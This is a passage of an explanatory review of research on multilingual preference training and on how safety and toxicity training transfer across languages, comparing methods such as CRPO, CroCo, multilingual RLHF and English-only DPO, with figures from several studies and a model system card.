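$$\sum_{i\text{ above }j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

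With only two answers and $\Delta_{ij}=1$, this is the DPO loss. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on how much the two answers differ in value (the researchers set the values to 9, 7, 5 and 4) and on how far apart the model currently ranks them. CRPO also includes an SFT loss on the good Swahili answer.

If the model already ranks all four answers correctly, the weight is 0.74 for preferring the good Swahili answer to the good English one, and 0.52 for preferring it to the bad Swahili one. The model therefore learns directly that a Swahili prompt should be answered in Swahili.

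The order matters because the model tended to revert to English when the researchers weighted every pair equally. They ranked a good English answer above a bad Swahili one so that the ranking would not depend on language alone. Reversing those two answers lowered Llama 3's win rate in four of the five languages they tested but raised it from 62% to 67% in Swahili, possibly because the model needed stronger training to use Swahili at all.

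CRPO did better than SFT with DPO in every case in the table, but it did not always do better than SFT alone. Llama 2 still did worse with CRPO than with SFT alone in Swahili and Bengali. Mistral did slightly better with CRPO than with SFT alone in Swahili and slightly worse in Bengali, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### CroCo and the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues trained on translated answers, which may have caused some of the damage. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) translated only the prompts for its preference training. It used two instruction-tuned models, Tiny Aya and the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM. Each model generated 64 answers to every prompt, and a reward model scored them. The reward model was trained on English comparisons but started from Qwen3, a multilingual model.

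For each prompt, the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. If the scores for a prompt average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the rejected answer is the one closest to −1. Earlier work in English had found that such an answer worked better than the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

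Zhang and colleagues compared CroCo with SFT on translated prompts and answers. On reading, knowledge and grammar tests in seven European languages, SFT on all the languages together lowered EuroLLM's scores by 4 to 10 points and Tiny Aya's by 4 to 11. CroCo changed the scores by no more than 1.3 points.

The researchers also tried SFT on each model's own highest-scoring answers, which the Norwegian study did not test. Tiny Aya still lost 4.5 to 10.5 points, so translated wording can't be the only reason SFT did harm. The learning rate may be another, since it was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO. The Norwegian study's comparison is fairer in this respect, because its learning rate was only twice as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning.

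Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training answers must come from the model being trained. When they trained EuroLLM on Tiny Aya's answers instead, the average gain across the seven languages fell from 0.4 points to 0.2. The evidence is weak because both gains are very small and Tiny Aya is a smaller model that may write worse answers.

They also tested a version of DPO in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, as the Norwegian policy did. They tried it only in Danish, where it brought no clear improvement, while DPO on a fixed set of answers gained about 0.6 points. They suspect that continual training on fresh scores amplifies the reward model's errors. Such training can work, as it did in Norwegian, although the students there rated fluency rather than test performance.

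The researchers trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have less data. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, CroCo improved open-ended answers in all four languages and did better than either kind of SFT. The gap to the larger Gemma 3 12B narrowed only in Galician and Maltese.

The paper also includes a model trained with implicit cross-lingual rewarding, which scored 4 to 10 points below the original EuroLLM in four languages. But that model started from Llama 3, so the gap mostly reflects the different base model and is weak evidence about the two training methods.

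### What each method needs

| Study | Answers used for training | What ranks them | What measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel and colleagues | The model's own | Mistral Nemo | Native speakers, for fluency only |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own | The effect of English DPO | GPT-4 |
| *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* | Okapi's | ChatGPT | A reward model trained on Okapi |
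| Lee and colleagues | Translations from English | The original English labels | GPT-5 and a reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's own | An English-trained reward model | Two language models |

The three methods that use the model's own answers only work if the model can already write the language. If a share $p$ of its answers are good, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. When 1% are good, eight answers include a good one 8% of the time, ten answers 10% of the time and 64 answers 47% of the time. CroCo's larger number of answers therefore helps with a weak model but takes much more computation. If the model can't write a good Swahili answer, more attempts won't help. Translated answers can at least give it words and phrases that it would not have produced.

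Preference training also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. All eight judges in the Norwegian study scored between 86% and 92% on Norwegian comprehension tests, so the study didn't test a judge that barely understands the language. CroCo's reward model chose the better answer 88% of the time across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, but these do not include Galician, Irish, Maltese or Welsh. CRPO avoids the problem by keeping the English labels, which assumes that the better answer is still better after translation, but a clumsy translation into Swahili could reverse the order.

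Model judges can disagree about whether the training worked. Zhang and colleagues used two judges to compare Tiny Aya before and after CroCo. In Danish, the new version won 61% of comparisons according to Qwen3.6 but 49% according to Magistral, a model from Mistral. In Dutch, the figures were 66% and 54%. Magistral was less accurate on M-RewardBench, at 79% compared with 91%. But Qwen3.6 comes from the same family as the model behind CroCo's reward model, so both may rate responses highly that users would not.

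Native speakers could settle such disagreements, and hiring them need not be expensive. In the Norwegian study, the five students each spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 comparisons. At 236 kroner an hour, wages for the whole test would total about 18,000 to 24,000 kroner.

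## Harmful and toxic answers across languages

Developers also use preference training to make models refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic language. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for toxic text only with English prompts, so their results don't show whether the training also worked in other languages. In 2024, one study of other models found that safety training had little effect in low-resource languages, while another found that training in English alone sharply reduced toxic text in 17 languages.

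### Safety training in ten languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on safety examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of English prompts, each with two answers that people had compared. They machine-translated the examples into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They first used SFT on the good answers in all ten languages. Then they trained a reward model on the translated pairs and used PPO to train the SFT model against it, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

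To test the models, the researchers translated harmful requests into each language and the models' answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was harmful if it went along with the request, harmless if it refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the point. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers:

$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{irrelevant rate}=\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

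If 60 of 100 answers are irrelevant, 30 harmful and 10 refusals, the irrelevant rate is 60% and the harmful rate is 75%, because the harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers. The table gives both rates in percent, averaged over the five languages in each group. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own tuned version of Llama 2.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Irrelevant, high-resource | Irrelevant, low-resource |
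|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 77.4 | 80.4 | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| Multilingual SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Multilingual SFT and RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 9.2 | 63.2 |

SFT lowered the rate of harmful answers by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. RLHF then reversed almost half of the improvement in high-resource languages and three quarters of it in low-resource ones. Neither stage changed the rate of irrelevant answers much. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since safety examples do little to teach a model to follow instructions in general.

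Only about a quarter of the answers in low-resource languages counted toward the harmful rate. With 100 requests per language, about 120 answers would count, giving a margin of error of 7 points, so the 2.4-point difference between the base model and the RLHF model could easily be due to chance.

The two rates for each language together give the share of all requests that a model refused. The base model refused about 8% of requests in high-resource languages and 5% in low-resource ones. Multilingual SFT raised these shares to 16% and 8%, and Llama 2 Chat refused 58% and 16%. Most of Llama 2 Chat's failures in low-resource languages were therefore irrelevant rather than harmful answers.

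### Training in English or Kamba alone

Shen and colleagues also trained models on a single language. English SFT reduced the rate of harmful answers in English from 86% to 43%. But the average rate in the other four high-resource languages fell only from 75% to 71%, and in the low-resource languages it stayed at about 80%. In French, the rate rose from 70% to 76%. English RLHF had a similarly small effect outside English.

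SFT on Kamba, a language of Kenya, didn't reduce harmful answers even in Kamba, where the rate was 74% before training and 75% afterwards. Shen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is probably pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and a gap opened only after tuning. Every language had the same tuning examples, so a shortage of safety data in the low-resource languages can't explain the gap. If the model had learned too little Kamba in pretraining to understand a request, it could hardly learn from Kamba examples which requests to refuse.

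Poor translation could also explain this result. The Kamba training examples, test requests and graded answers all passed through the same translation program, and the researchers had no budget for a high-quality human evaluation. Training on examples written by Kamba speakers would have shown how much of the failure came from the translations.

To test the effect of pretraining more directly, the researchers repeated the multilingual SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the tuned Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. This supports the argument only weakly, because more pretraining text should have helped most in the languages that lacked it.

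Llama 2 Chat's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 23.4 points below the base model's, which suggests that more extensive tuning can help in those languages. Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data covered. If the data was mostly English, as Marchisio and colleagues infer for Meta's tuning data in general, some of the training's effect must have transferred to other languages. The larger Llama 2 Chat often answered in English when the prompt was in another language. Shen's test would not have penalized this, so an English refusal to a Hausa prompt would have counted as harmless.

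### A reward model that guessed

The multilingual reward model chose the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, where it did no better than chance. Extra training examples designed to strengthen it raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. On general tasks, the reward models that Gureja and colleagues tested were also less accurate outside English, but on average they stayed well above chance.

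PPO trains the policy to raise its score even when the reward model's scores are unreliable, so the policy may have learned something unrelated to harm. This could explain why RLHF undid most of SFT's average improvement in low-resource languages.

It doesn't explain why RLHF also did worse than SFT in English, where the model trained only on English had a harmful rate of 60% after RLHF and 43% after SFT alone. RLHF was evidently not very effective in any language here. It can work better, since Llama 2 Chat, which Meta also trained with RLHF, had a harmful rate of 30% in English.

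### English training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO with only English data, which consisted of 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested six models on about 1,000 prompts per language that people had translated or written to provoke toxic text. The 17 languages included Arabic, Chinese, Czech, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swedish.

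For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
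| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These figures are high because a single toxic continuation among the 25 is enough to count. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, 46.8% would mean that about 2.5% of mGPT's continuations were toxic before training, and 3.9% would mean about 0.16% afterwards.

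The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only added parameters in them, which made up less than 2% of the total. The smaller BLOOM also remained more toxic when trained this way than when fully trained.

After the training, the models' continuations were less predictable, as measured by a separate multilingual model, which usually means they were less fluent. Part of this drop in predictability may be unavoidable, because about 40% of the prompts already contained toxic words, and a polite continuation of an insult is unusual. The larger models' continuations also became more repetitive. On three multiple-choice tests in Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, the larger BLOOM model's scores changed by less than one point.

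### Neurons that respond in many languages

Li and colleagues traced the transfer to neurons in mGPT that respond to toxic text in many languages. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 8,192 of them. For an internal state $x$, a layer's neurons together add

$$\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=g(k_j\cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_j$ determines which states activate neuron $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely. The function $g$ leaves strong positive signals almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. If a toxic Swedish prompt produces nearly the same state as its English translation, it activates the same neurons. Training that weakens these neurons' response to the English prompt also weakens their response to the Swedish one.

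To find neurons linked to toxicity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments from mGPT's internal states. They picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors most resembled the direction the classifier learned, and found that 36 of these were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. One promotes tokens such as "propaganda", "corrupt", the German and Swedish word "Politiker", and the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. The selection was imperfect, since the researchers could not identify a toxic theme for at least a dozen of the 36.

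Turning down all 36 neurons, without any DPO, lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also made the neurons less active in every language. This is good evidence that they contribute to toxic text in many languages and that suppressing them is one way English training can transfer to other languages. These experiments used only mGPT, so the other models may work differently.

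### Which languages improved most

If transfer depends on shared internal states, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with 200 prompts and their translations. For each translated prompt, they found the English prompt with the most similar internal state and counted how often it was the original. This retrieval accuracy, averaged over the layers, correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity in mGPT. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models and 0.78 in Llama 2.

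Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish were among the languages with the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops. Arabic, Czech, Hindi and Korean had the smallest drops and also the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation may partly reflect how well the model had learned each language, as well as how closely the model's representation of it matched English.

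Retrieval accuracy could still be useful to developers, because measuring it requires translated sentences but no safety training. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages, so retrieval accuracy would give a rough forecast. The study's languages all have medium or large amounts of text, because Perspective API supports few others.

### Why the two studies disagree

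The choice of languages explains some of the disagreement. Shen's five low-resource languages all have less text than Swedish or Spanish, where Li and colleagues found the strongest transfer. But English SFT in Shen's experiment also had little effect in Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish, all of which Li and colleagues tested. Both groups used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained only a small set of added parameters, so differences in language and model can't fully explain the disagreement.

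The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A model can avoid toxic text by making certain words and themes less likely, and neurons shared between languages can account for much of that change. Recognizing a harmful request takes more understanding, because the request may contain no offensive words and a harmful answer can be polite. The model also has to refuse, which the base version of Llama 2 rarely did in any language, whereas most of the continuations in Li's test were harmless even before training.

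The two tests also treat irrelevant answers differently. A nonsensical continuation passes Li's toxicity test as long as it isn't toxic, while Shen and colleagues count irrelevant answers separately. If they had reported only the share of all answers that were harmful, Llama 2 Chat would have looked safer in low-resource languages (21%) than in high-resource ones (32%), simply because so many of its low-resource answers were irrelevant.

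Another difference is that DPO trains directly against toxic continuations, while SFT only makes good answers more likely. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Shen's results to the task, but neither study isolates the task's effect. Researchers could isolate it by training one model on English toxicity data and another on English refusal data, using DPO for both, and testing them in the same languages.

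### Claude's answers in seven languages

Newer models refuse harmful requests far more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. An answer counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the requested harm.

| Setting | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of acceptable requests |
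|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| With Claude.ai's system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before the conversation. These figures combine all seven languages, so they give limited information about any one language. If each language had the same number of requests, a combined rate of 99.53% would mean that no language was below 96.7%. The combined rate without a system prompt, 94.67%, could in principle include a language as low as 63%.

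Large gaps of that kind seem unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a harmless rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. The subject of the request made a bigger difference, and the model did worst on illegal and controlled substances. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower harmless rate for that model than for Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

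These rates come from finished models, so they don't show whether safe answers in Hindi came from English training or from Hindi examples. Anthropic's seven-language test also doesn't cover Hausa, Igbo or Kamba, which have far less text available than Hindi.
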